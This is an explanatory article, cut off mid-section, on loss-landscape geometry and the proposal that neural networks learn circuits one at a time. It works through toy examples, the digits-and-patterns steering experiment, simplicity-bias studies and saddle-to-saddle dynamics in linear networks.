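# Loss-landscape valleys and the sequential learning of circuits in neural networks

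## Loss landscapes, circuits and what counts as a valley

In 2023, Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky proposed that neural networks learn circuits, the working parts of a network, in sequence. In their account, training finds a valley in the loss landscape that belongs to one circuit, then searches inside it until it meets the valley of a second circuit. Training then continues in the region where the two valleys overlap. They added that early circuits mostly last to the end of training, though a network that runs short of weights may overwrite some of them.

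Testing that account requires defining its terms, especially "valley." Researchers use the near-synonym "basin" in two senses, and a network can be in two basins at once under only one of them.

### The landscape and the descent

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Small experimental networks have thousands of weights, and large language models have billions. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. With squared error, a common choice, it is the sum of the squared differences between each output and the right answer. Once the data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so we can picture each setting of the weights as a location and the loss there as a height. The resulting surface is called the loss landscape. It has as many horizontal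 dimensions as the network has weights, which is why drawings of hills and valleys easily mislead.

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the current weights, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. It uses no information about the landscape further ahead. In practice, it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the data, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and much of what they know about the order of learning comes from comparing these copies.

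Plain gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a minimum, where no small move lowers the loss, or a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Telling them apart requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. The eigenvalue is positive where the surface bends upward, negative where it bends downward, and zero where it is flat to second order.

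### What a circuit is

The word "circuit" comes from mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the parts are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, with these parts as nodes and an edge wherever one part reads another's output. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use the term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on some task. They acknowledge that this definition depends on the search method.

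The basic tool of the search is ablation, which means disabling a part of the network and measuring how performance changes. The experimenter can set the part's activation (its output for a given input) to zero, or replace it with an average or with the activation from a different input. If performance on the task collapses, the part was needed for the task. The reverse test restores a part's normal activation during a run on a corrupted input, to see whether that is enough to bring the behaviour back. Results can change with the choice of replacement, so two careful groups may report different circuits for the same model and task.

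A subgraph is also only part of an explanation, because it shows where a network carries out an algorithm but not what the algorithm is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) distinguishes the algorithm from its location in the network and requires a mapping between the two.

### A circuit as a surface in weight space

The staged account needs a more geometrical definition of a circuit, so it treats a circuit as a relationship among weights that holds when the circuit is working. This relationship can be written as an equation, and the weight settings that satisfy it form a surface with fewer dimensions than the full weight space.

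Three weights are enough to see it. Take a model that outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ and give it one training example, the input (1, 1, 1) with the right answer 1. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, use this example for any number of weights. The model fits it exactly when $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$, and those settings form a flat plane. The plane has codimension 1, meaning one dimension fewer than the space around it. Now add a second example, the input (1, −1, 0) with the right answer 0. It requires $w_1 = w_2$, which is another plane. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors:

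$$L = (w_1 + w_2 + w_3 - 1)^2 + (w_1 - w_2)^2$$

The planes cross along the line of settings $(t, t, 1 - 2t)$, where both requirements hold. If we treat each requirement as a very small circuit, each plane is the floor of a valley and the line is the floor of the joint valley.

Suppose the weights start at (2, 0, 1), where each term contributes 4 to the loss of 8. Lowering all three weights by 2/3 puts them on the first plane, at (4/3, −2/3, 1/3), and reduces the loss to 4. Lowering $w_1$ by 1 while raising $w_2$ at the same rate then brings the weights to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where the loss is 0 and the second circuit also works. The sum stays constant throughout this second step, so the weights stay on the first plane and the first circuit stays intact.

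From the same start, gradient descent shrinks both errors together, the error in the sum like $e^{-6t}$ and the error in the difference like $e^{-4t}$, so it does not follow the two-legged route. If the second term had a hundredth of the weight, its error would shrink like $e^{-0.04t}$, and the path would come very close to that route. Crossing surfaces therefore make a staged search possible, but producing one also requires something else, in this case a gap in scale between the two terms.

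The Hessian of this loss has eigenvalues 6, 4 and 0, with the zero in the direction along the line. Cooper (2018) proved the general version in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. It applies to a network with $n$ weights, smooth activation functions and a single output number, trained on $d$ data points, with $n$ larger than $d$. Each data point contributes one equation and so removes one dimension. The settings with zero loss therefore form a smooth surface of dimension $n - d$, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. Where the surfaces defined by the separate equations cross cleanly, the Hessian has $d$ positive eigenvalues and $n - d$ zeros. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates the result for $b$ output numbers, in which case each data point removes $b$ dimensions. The theorem allows the zero-loss surface to be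 empty, and a joint valley can be empty for the same reason, which is that the equations may have no common solution. For example, the planes $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 2$ never meet.

Codimension also affects how likely a random line or plane is to meet a surface. In three dimensions, a random line meets a given plane with probability one but almost surely misses a given line, while a random plane meets that line with probability one. Araya and colleagues use this to define the intrinsic dimension of a learning problem as the smallest $d$ for which a random flat $d$-dimensional slice of weight space meets the set of solutions with probability one. For flat solution sets, it equals the codimension, so it is 1 for the given plane and 2 for the given line. For other shapes it can differ from the codimension, and for any bounded set it equals the total number of weights.

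Cooper's equations don't carry over directly to circuits, because they come from data points, and an interesting circuit handles many data points with the same few weights. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published conversation, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob partly bridge this gap by treating the memorising of a single data point as a tiny circuit. Its effective dimension is about one, meaning that training has roughly one number to get right. Vaintrob concedes there that in some sense one can call anything a circuit. For a circuit in a language model, researchers usually have a subgraph and some ablation scores but no equation, so describing its valley as a surface is an idealisation. A circuit that is slightly off also still mostly works, so the valley is a thickened surface, with the exact relationship running through the middle.

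A surface does not necessarily keep the weights on it, though some surfaces do. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove that if two hidden units ever have identical weights, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps) keeps them identical. But these surfaces play a different role from those in the 2023 account. In Zhang, Saxe and Latham's theory, the network advances by breaking such an equality, which frees another unit to do something new, whereas in the 2023 account each new circuit adds a relationship.

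### Enough weights, or too few

With three weights, a third independent equation leaves a single point, and a fourth generally leaves no solution. An overparametrised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, and an underparametrised one has too few to fit them all. The exact definitions vary. Cooper compares the number of weights with the number of data points, while *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) calls a network overparametrised if it is wider than the minimum width needed to reach zero loss, and underparametrised if it is narrower.

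According to Vaintrob, some of the networks that he and Rimsky trained could memorise their data, but one narrow layer left room for only some of the possible general-purpose circuits. This matters for overwriting because a network with plenty of weights for its data can still have too few for those circuits.

It is unclear how overparametrised real networks are. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* describes them as usually mildly overparametrised. A forum post, *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, calls real language models underparametrised, unlike the heavily overparametrised toy model in which researchers studied grokking, a late, fast rise in test accuracy after a network already fits its training data. The post looks right about language models by Cooper's count, since they commonly train on many more words than they have weights.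 Results from the toy models may therefore not apply to them.

### Two meanings of "basin"

In the conversation with Hänni, Vaintrob says that he uses "basin" very loosely, almost as a synonym for "circuit". He means a local region of lower loss around the weight settings for which a circuit is on. He and Rimsky also call this a valley, and it need not be a minimum. Memorising one of $n$ training examples makes a dip of order $1/n$ in the loss, but the floor of the dip can still slope down in another direction, which lets the search continue inside it.

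*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes how the first, general stage of training creates a "basic capability basin", and later stages create basins for safety, mathematics and coding near it. Models perform almost identically inside a basin but quickly lose their abilities outside it. This edge is sharp partly because of how benchmarks measure performance. The basins appear mainly when a benchmark grades the answers a model generates, while the landscape stays smooth when the benchmark uses the likelihood the model assigns to an answer.

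A commenter under *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, arguing over a network that learned modular addition, defines a basin much more strictly. Two points share a basin only if the network runs the same algorithm at both, with the same intermediate representations as well as the same outputs. Internal symmetries must turn one point into the other, such as swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections. The commenter writes that a network "can’t be in multiple basins simultaneously," and on this definition any new piece of circuitry puts it in a new one.

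The three-weight example shows how the two uses differ. Under Vaintrob's use, the end point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) lies in both valleys because both relationships hold there. Under the strict use, the halfway point (4/3, −2/3, 1/3) has one piece of circuitry and the end point has two, so they are different algorithms in different basins. The second leg of the walk therefore leaves the first basin, even though the sum of the weights stays at 1.

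The choice between these uses affects how one interprets evidence, though it doesn't change any fact about the weights. Evidence that a network passes through dozens of strict basins during training does not show that it ever left its first valley. "Valley" is the safer word for the informal idea.

### Three ways for a circuit to survive

A claim that an early circuit survived training can mean that the network still does what the circuit made it do, that the same components still carry that behaviour, or that the same relationship among the weights still holds. The third sense is the closest to staying in a valley.

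An invented network shows how much these can differ. It has two hidden units and its task is to double a number $x$. Unit 1 multiplies $x$ by $a_1$ and then by $b_1$, unit 2 does the same with $a_2$ and $b_2$, and the output is the sum. At an early checkpoint, unit 1 produces the entire output, and the circuit is defined by $a_1b_1 = 2$. The other rows show alternative results that later training could have produced.

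| Checkpoint | $a_1b_1$ | $a_2b_2$ | Output | Behaviour remains? | Same component carries it? | $a_1b_1 = 2$ holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 × 1 | 0 | $2x$ | – | – | – |
| Rescaled | 4 × ½ | 0 | $2x$ | yes | yes | yes |
| Shared | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 | $2x$ | yes | in part | no |
| Moved | 0 | 2 × 1 | $2x$ | yes | no | no |
| Cancelled | 2 × 1 | 2 × (−1) | 0 | no | only if unit 2 is off | yes |

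After rescaling, both of unit 1's weights have changed but the circuit has survived in every sense, so comparing weights one by one would wrongly suggest that it was lost. In the cancelled case, a behavioural test detects no doubling, but ablating unit 2 restores it. The last column depends on which equation one chooses, since $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = 2$ holds at every checkpoint except the cancelled one.

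*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists "backup" and "negative" behaviour among the things that circuit-finding algorithms handle badly in real networks. Backup parts take over when an ablation removes the usual ones, and negative parts work against the task, similar to unit 2 in the cancelled case.

The search for circuits is also noisy. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a simple copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits looked different across frequency bands, but the edges distinctive to one band also worked in the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated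 extractions within one band gave different subgraphs.

That study compared circuits within finished models, not across training, but a subgraph that changes between checkpoints is equally weak evidence that the mechanism changed. The researchers' remedy is to repeat the extraction and keep only the edges that most runs select.

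## The proposal: find one valley, then search inside it

Vaintrob and Rimsky set out the staged account in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023), a forum post from a summer research programme in AI safety. They argue that gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss most easily from the current weights, a tendency they call the low-hanging fruit prior. A series of easy gains need not add up to a simple solution, so they dispute the common explanation that large networks generalise because training favours simple solutions.

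### From one circuit to the next

SGD follows only the local gradient, so training is a greedy search that takes nearby improvements even if a better solution lies farther away.

Some improvements are sudden: the loss drops when a group of weights settles into a relationship that handles part of the task. Vaintrob and Rimsky liken such a drop to grokking and say the relationship often lasts for the rest of training. The weights can keep changing, but only in ways that preserve it, until the search reaches the next valley.

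They claim only that circuits often survive, meaning that the relationship among their weights still holds. Once the circuits begin to use up the available weights, the network "may leave certain shallow valleys while pursuing new, deeper ones." Their observation that large circuits mostly survive to the end of training comes from small models and models whose training stopped before it converged. Stopping early matters because it also leaves less time for circuits to be overwritten.

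Overwriting is also hard to reconcile with a greedy search. A network that leaves a shallow valley for a deeper one gives up the first circuit's contribution, but gradient descent with very small steps never raises the loss. So either the exchange is gradual, with the new circuit lowering the loss at every step by at least as much as the old circuit's decline raises it, or noise from small batches carries the weights over a ridge. Vaintrob and Rimsky don't specify which.

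### Two small circuits or one larger one

A prior here is a ranking of solutions by how likely training is to produce them. The Solomonoff prior, a standard formal version of the preference for simplicity, halves a solution's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program. The usual reason to expect something similar in neural networks is that a simple solution fixes few weights and leaves the others free. It therefore fills a larger share of weight space, and training is more likely to end up there. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates this share from the volume of the region around a trained network where its loss or behaviour stays nearly the same. It treats that volume as the probability that randomly drawn weights land in the region.

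In their counterexample, Vaintrob and Rimsky compare two algorithms that reach the same loss. The first consists of two circuits, each with 10 parameters to get right, and each circuit lowers the loss without the other. The second is a single solution with 15 parameters, and no part of it helps until all 15 are right. The second is simpler by parameter count, 15 against 20, but they expect training to find the first. To see why, suppose each parameter is a coin flip. Getting $n$ flips right at once takes $2^n$ guesses on average.

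| Search method | Two 10-parameter circuits | One 15-parameter solution |
|---|---|---|
| Guess all parameters together | $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 | $2^{15}$ = 32,768 |
| Keep the first circuit, then guess the second | 2 × $2^{10}$ = 2,048 | $2^{15}$ = 32,768 |

If the search guesses all the parameters together, the 15-parameter solution is 32 times easier to hit than the pair of circuits. But the loss drops when the first circuit is right, so the search can keep that circuit and guess only the other 10 parameters. The pair is then 16 times easier to hit than the 15-parameter solution. This reversal depends entirely on the intermediate drop in loss. If the first circuit didn't lower the loss until the second was in place, there would be no signal to keep it, and the top row would apply.

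If this argument is right, a trained network should consist largely of shallow circuits and rules of thumb that work in parallel. Long chains of steps can still form, because each later circuit can take the outputs of earlier ones as its input.

### Gradient descent does not guess

Gradient descent doesn't choose parameters at random, and Vaintrob and Rimsky acknowledge that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how easy a circuit is to learn. How poor depends on how the parameters interact. If the loss is a plain sum of squared errors, one per parameter, gradient flow shrinks all the errors at the same rate, so 15 parameters take no longer to learn than 10, and the exponential growth in learning time disappears.

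The preference for divisible solutions comes back when the parameters only help together. In an invented example, a circuit outputs the product of $k$ weights, all starting at 0.5, and the loss is the squared difference between that product and 1. The gradient on each weight is roughly proportional to the product of the others, which starts at $0.5^{k-1}$, or 1/512 for 10 weights and 1/16,384 for 15. Gradient flow needs about 16 units of time to bring the 10-weight product close to 1, and about 315 for the 15-weight product. Two separate 10-weight circuits, each with its own term in the loss, also need only about 16 units. The preference therefore doesn't depend on guessing. But both circuits finish at the same moment in this example, so a preference for divisible solutions does not imply that a network learns its circuits one at a time.

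Experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues, summarised in *a brief note on simplicity bias*, pose a more direct challenge. Among functions that fit the training data perfectly, the team compared how often an optimiser such as SGD finds a given function with how often random weights produce it. The two probabilities were approximately equal. If that held everywhere, the path of training would hardly matter, and the 15-parameter solution would be favoured 32 to 1. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues accordingly attribute the prior over functions to the network's architecture, which is set before training. Vaintrob and Rimsky did not run an experiment to distinguish the two views, which would need a task with one short, indivisible solution and one longer solution that divides into useful parts.

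### The digits-and-patterns experiment

They did test the related prediction that if a task has two solutions of comparable difficulty, a network should learn both, at least in part, even though one would be enough. Their companion post, *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, describes the experiment. They used MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They also generated random 6 × 6 black-and-white patterns, gave each a random label from 0 to 9, and enlarged them to 28 × 28. Each training image was the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a pattern with the same label, so a network could classify it by recognising the digit or by memorising the patterns. They set up the two tasks to have about the same effective dimension, on the order of 100.

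A small convolutional network, a common design for images, reached about 95% accuracy on these mixtures after training only on them. It also correctly classified more than half of the pure digits and more than half of the pure patterns, compared with 10% by chance, so it had learned something about both. Vaintrob and Rimsky report that it learned the two at comparable rates and that the digit-reading part seemed more stable. They conjecture that the network learned small pieces of both tasks, always picking up the easiest piece next, but final accuracies don't show the order in which it learned them.

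Next they tried to damage one circuit and spare the other. They used a modified network with extra training on the pure digits and pure patterns, because it gave a cleaner signal. They report, from what they call quick observations, that the unmodified network behaves similarly. But the extra training pushes the network to handle each source separately, so the steering results are weaker evidence about what training on mixed images alone produces.

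The change they made to the weights was

$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I - V^{\top}V)\,v$$

where $t$ sets the size of the change. To ablate the pattern circuit, they chose as $v$ a top eigenvector of the Hessian for the loss on pure patterns, which is a direction in which that loss curves sharply. The rows of $V$ are the top eigenvectors for the loss on pure digits, and multiplying by $I - V^{\top}V$ removes from $v$ whatever lies along them. What remains should damage pattern recognition and leave digit recognition alone. Swapping the two datasets gives a direction that ablates the digit circuit instead.

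The method worked much as Vaintrob and Rimsky intended. As the weights moved, the loss on the preserved task hardly rose, while the loss on the ablated task became high. But the loss on mixed images also rose, to about a tenth of the loss on the ablated task. They had expected to find a direction in which the loss on mixed images stayed flat, because every mixed image still contains the feature that the surviving circuit uses.

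They explain the rise with a toy calculation. Each of two classifiers gives the right label with near certainty on 90% of images and spreads its probability evenly over the ten labels on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91%. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. The loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for an even spread and almost zero for a near-certain right answer, so each classifier has an average loss of 0.1 ln 10 ≈ 0.23.

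We can combine the two classifiers by adding the scores they give each label. On an image that is hard for only one of them, that classifier adds the same score to every label, so the other determines the prediction. If their hard images are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of images are hard for both, and the combined loss is 0.01 ln 10 ≈ 0.023. Losing either circuit therefore multiplies the loss by ten, even though the two can look redundant by accuracy, at 91% each.

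The sum predicts that, after a clean ablation, the loss on mixed images will equal the surviving circuit's loss on its own pure images, but in the experiment the mixed-image loss was higher. Perhaps the damaged circuit kept adding wrong scores, whereas the toy classifier would add neutral ones.

### Flat and sloped canyons

That unexpected rise changed Vaintrob and Rimsky's picture of the landscape around the trained network. Close to the minimum, where a quadratic function approximates the loss well, the curvature along their steering directions was within the range of the top ten or so Hessian eigenvalues. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, describe classifiers as having one direction of high positive curvature per class, which would mean ten for a digit classifier. Giving up one of the two circuits therefore increased the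 loss faster than moving in most other directions. The steering directions were not eigenvectors, and they looked somewhat like random directions of fairly high curvature, so the Hessian at the minimum was not enough to identify them.

Farther from the central minimum, the loss surface stopped being quadratic and the two solutions appeared as separate canyons. On the floor of a canyon, the loss was at a minimum in every direction perpendicular to the line back to the centre. Along that line, the loss decreased towards the centre, where both circuits work.

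Whether the floor slopes matters a great deal for a staged search, because gradient descent can move along a valley only if the loss falls along it. A two-variable example makes this concrete. It is invented for illustration and does not come from their post:

$$L = x^2y^2 + a(x^2 + y^2)$$

Let $x$ be the remaining error of circuit A and $y$ the remaining error of circuit B. The first term is zero when either error is zero, so either circuit is enough to solve the main task. The second term, with a small positive $a$, further rewards having both. The two canyons lie along the axes, and the joint valley is at the origin.

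Suppose gradient flow starts at (2, 1) with $a = 0$. Both $x^2$ and $y^2$ shrink at the rate $4x^2y^2$, so $x^2 - y^2$ stays at 4 − 1 = 3, and the path ends at (√3, 0), or about (1.73, 0). There, circuit B works and the loss is zero, so training stops while circuit A is still far from working.

With $a = 0.01$, the path begins almost identically. After one unit of time, $y$ has fallen below 0.01 and $x$ is about 1.70. But the valley floor now slopes, so the point slides along the axis towards the origin, with $x$ shrinking like $e^{-0.02t}$. It takes another 1/(2$a$) = 50 units of time for $x$ to fall from 1.70 to 0.62. The fast fall in $y$ represents the first circuit forming, after which the second forms slowly inside the first one's valley as $x$ shrinks.

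At the origin, the curvature is $2a = 0.02$ in every direction, so the Hessian there doesn't show the canyons. On the $x$-axis, the curvature across the canyon is $2x^2 + 2a$, which is 6.02 at $x = \sqrt{3}$ but only 0.04 at $x = 0.1$. Within about 0.1 of the origin, the canyons merge into a round bowl. Vaintrob and Rimsky saw the same two scales in their network, with indistinguishable solutions close in and canyons farther out.

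They had first imagined canyons with flat floors. They argue that training in such a landscape would usually get stuck after one circuit, and that a network that did learn both would mostly learn them at once. The example is consistent with this. From a start on the diagonal, such as (1.5, 1.5), $x$ and $y$ stay equal and the two circuits form together. That also happens on the sloped surface, so a slope isn't enough to produce a sequence. The slope also can't be very steep. With $a = 100$, the path from (2, 1) runs almost straight to the origin. Learning the circuits one at a time requires unequal starting errors and a floor that slopes much more gently than the walls.

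### When one solution is enough

Three years before the post, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks that behaved as if they were stuck on a flat floor. They stacked an MNIST digit on a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half of the image gave the label. The photographs were learnable alone, as one of the networks reached 95.4% on them, yet all four architectures relied exclusively on the digit. Randomising the photographs had essentially no effect on the outputs, while randomising the digits reduced the networks to chance. Shah and colleagues also proved that, in a network with one hidden layer and on a simplified dataset, training leaves the weights on the harder feature close to their starting values.

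In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer network on the same kind of image. Swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the photographs changed nothing. Yunis then trained many new networks from scratch, one after another, barring each from the three strongest directions in every weight matrix of all the earlier networks. Only the later networks used the photographs. Switching to Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively more gradient to weaker directions, did not make the network rely on the photographs.

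The two sets of evidence are compatible, because Vaintrob and Rimsky limit their prediction to solutions of comparable complexity "in a suitable SGD sense." They matched their digits and patterns for difficulty, while the other evidence comes from unequal tasks, since telling a zero from a one is much easier than telling a car from a truck. But this limit makes the prediction hard to refute unless researchers can measure difficulty beforehand.

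One candidate is how easily a linear readout can recover a feature from the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pairs of features, such as shape and texture, that each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one feature was always substantially easier to decode than the other, and sometimes the other was harder to decode than before training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that the feature easier to decode after training in that work was typically the one that had been easier to decode at initialisation. Which feature is easier also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that, on collages of digits and photographs, changing only the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies) shifted the network's reliance from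 one half of the collage to the other.

The toy sum suggests that the difference also depends on how much loss the first circuit leaves. With no circuit, the loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The first 91% classifier removes 2.07 of that and the second removes only 0.21, because few hard images remain. A perfect first classifier would leave the second nothing to improve, and digit recognition with only zeros and ones comes close to that. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes the favourable case, in which a network has fully learned a shortcut, so the examples that fit the shortcut contribute little gradient and the minority that contradict it can drive the learning of something else. Shah and colleagues' images contain no such minority. In a related effect called gradient starvation, features that a network learns early deprive the others of gradient. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven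 Visual Learning* (2026) reports this effect for image networks that begin with a few broad, low-frequency components, but notes that the researchers who introduced the term did not explicitly show gradients shrinking over training.

However, leftover errors do not always lead a network to learn harder features. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy with harder features that were always right. Networks trained on the harder features alone reached 100% on test data. Networks trained with the noisy simple feature as well got at least 98.4% of the training data right but only about 94 to 95% of the test data, and they relied only on the simple feature. They must have fitted many of the remaining training examples in a way that did not generalise, presumably by memorising them. If one memorised example counts as a tiny circuit,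 as Vaintrob allows, then memorising may have been the easiest thing left to learn. But the theory explains little if any outcome can be called the easiest after the fact.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers a stricter criterion. It treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the model and the data, so a more complex feature is worth adding only when it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens that of the model. In the toy sum, the second classifier saves 0.21 per image. Describing its ten coin-flip parameters takes 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9 in the same units, so adding it shortens the total description after about 34 images. Here compression and the low-hanging fruit prior both predict a second circuit. Their predictions differ for the indivisible 15-parameter solution, which an optimal compressor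 would select over the 20-parameter pair at equal loss. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved through the same series of solutions as an optimal compressor as the amount of training data increased, but they did not trace this series over a single run.

### One at a time, or several together

Vaintrob and Rimsky base their claims about the timing of circuits on networks they trained on modular addition. Circuits did form in sequence, but often in pairs or triples, which they admit complicates their account. They reason that a purely greedy search should find circuits one by one at independent random moments (a Poisson process), so close pairs would be unlikely. Some would still occur by chance, since in a Poisson process with a constant rate, about one gap in ten is shorter than a tenth of the average gap. They did no statistical analysis of the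 timing, and only a count over many runs could show whether pairs are more common than expected by chance.

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* questions more fundamentally whether circuits are learned in sequence. It argues that the gradient at the start of training points mostly towards memorisation but also slightly towards the general algorithm, so the circuits for both build up side by side from initialisation. The test loss changes noticeably only when the general circuits are almost right. On this view, entering a valley marks the completion of a circuit that has been forming for a long time. The two-variable example allows for this, since $x$ is already falling from 2 to 1.70 while $y$ collapses.

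The weaker claim that easy gains come first has better support. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found that simple image classifiers first rely on correlations between pairs of pixels and only later use the information that encodes edges. They also found that a power-law spectrum, a statistical regularity of natural images, can greatly speed up the later stage even when it doesn't help with classification. So the ease of a gain depends on the data as well as the circuit. It also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that gradient flow in simple linear networks learns components one by one from a small initialisation, whereas an idealised version of Muon learns them simultaneously. These results concern the order in which networks learn features and don't establish that the weights stay in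 an earlier valley.

Vaintrob and Rimsky measured only small networks, partly because the computation needed to find Hessian eigenvalues grows, by their rough estimate, with the square of the number of weights. In *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, they call their results a proof of concept and promise further posts on the independence of circuits and on a way to find circuits without separate pure datasets. A reader later asked whether they had ever explained how to do without the pure datasets. A later paper, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), also looks for circuits as directions in weight space, but finds them from gradients instead of Hessian eigenvectors.

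## Why gradient descent can learn one part at a time

Vaintrob and Rimsky based their staged account on a guessing model and on experiments with small networks. For some very simple networks, researchers can solve the equations of gradient flow exactly and work out when learning comes in steps. In those cases, the loss stays almost flat, drops quickly and then flattens again. During each plateau, the weights are close to a saddle, so researchers call the pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

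### Two modes, two drops

A two-layer linear network is the simplest network that can learn one part at a time. It multiplies its input by one weight matrix and the result by another, with no activation function in between, so it can compute only linear maps. Any linear map splits into independent channels called modes, each turning one input direction into one output direction. The strength of a mode is its singular value, and the number of modes with non-zero strength is the rank of the map.

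Suppose the network has to learn a map with two modes, of strengths 3 and 1. To keep things simple, let each mode have its own pair of weights, $u$ in the first layer and $v$ in the second, so that the network's current strength for that mode is $a = uv$. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(3 - a_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1 - a_2)^2$$

If $u$ and $v$ start equal, they stay equal, and under gradient flow each strength follows

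$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}}$$

where $s$ is the target strength and $a_0$ the starting value. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate this solution, apart from the unit of time, from a 2014 analysis by Saxe and colleagues. The factor $a$ keeps growth slow while the weights are small, because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight in the pair. The factor $s - a$ is larger for a stronger target, so the stronger mode grows faster. Starting both modes at 0.001 gives the following values.

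| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.014 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The strong mode reaches half its target at $t = \ln(2999)/6 \approx 1.33$ and the weak mode at $t = \ln(999)/2 \approx 3.45$. The loss falls from 5 to about 0.5 as the strong mode forms, then to 0 as the weak mode forms.

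The plateau between the two drops is short here, but starting both modes smaller lengthens it. If both start at a millionth, the gap between their halfway times grows from 2.1 to 4.4, while the weak mode still takes 2.2 units of time to climb from 10% to 90% of its target. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) contains a general theorem of this kind. For a starting size $\rho$, training stays near each saddle for a time of order $\log(1/\rho)$, then moves to the next in a time that doesn't depend on $\rho$.

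Real networks don't start with a separate pair of weights for each mode. When training starts from small random weights, the weights first turn towards the modes of the target while the loss is almost flat, and only then grow (earlier work recounted by Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026, in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*). Much therefore changes in the weights during a plateau. In the table, the weak mode has already grown fourteenfold by the time the strong one is half learned. The objection that circuits build up side by side from the start is therefore correct for this network, but the loss still falls in two steps, because a mode that grows in proportion to its current size barely affects the loss until near the end of its growth.

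The Hessian's eigenvalues describe the shape of the loss on the plateau between the two drops. For one pair of weights with loss $\tfrac12(s - uv)^2$, they are $s$ and $-s$ when $u = v = 0$, and $2s$ and 0 when $u = v = \sqrt{s}$. The strong mode, with $s = 3$, has already been learned, so it contributes 6 and 0 and its weights lie in a valley. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to moving along the valley floor, where $u_1$ grows and $v_1$ shrinks while their product stays at 3. The weak mode, with $s = 1$, has not yet been learned, so it contributes 1 and −1 and its weights are at a saddle. The eigenvalue −1 corresponds to the direction in which $u_2$ and $v_2$ grow together and the loss falls.

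During the second drop, gradient descent is literally searching inside a valley, because $u_1v_1 = 3$ holds throughout. At the end $u_2v_2 = 1$ holds as well, so the weights are in the joint valley. The valley floor is level where this search begins and gets steeper as the weak mode grows, unlike the floors of Vaintrob and Rimsky's sloped canyons.

### The same task with one hidden unit

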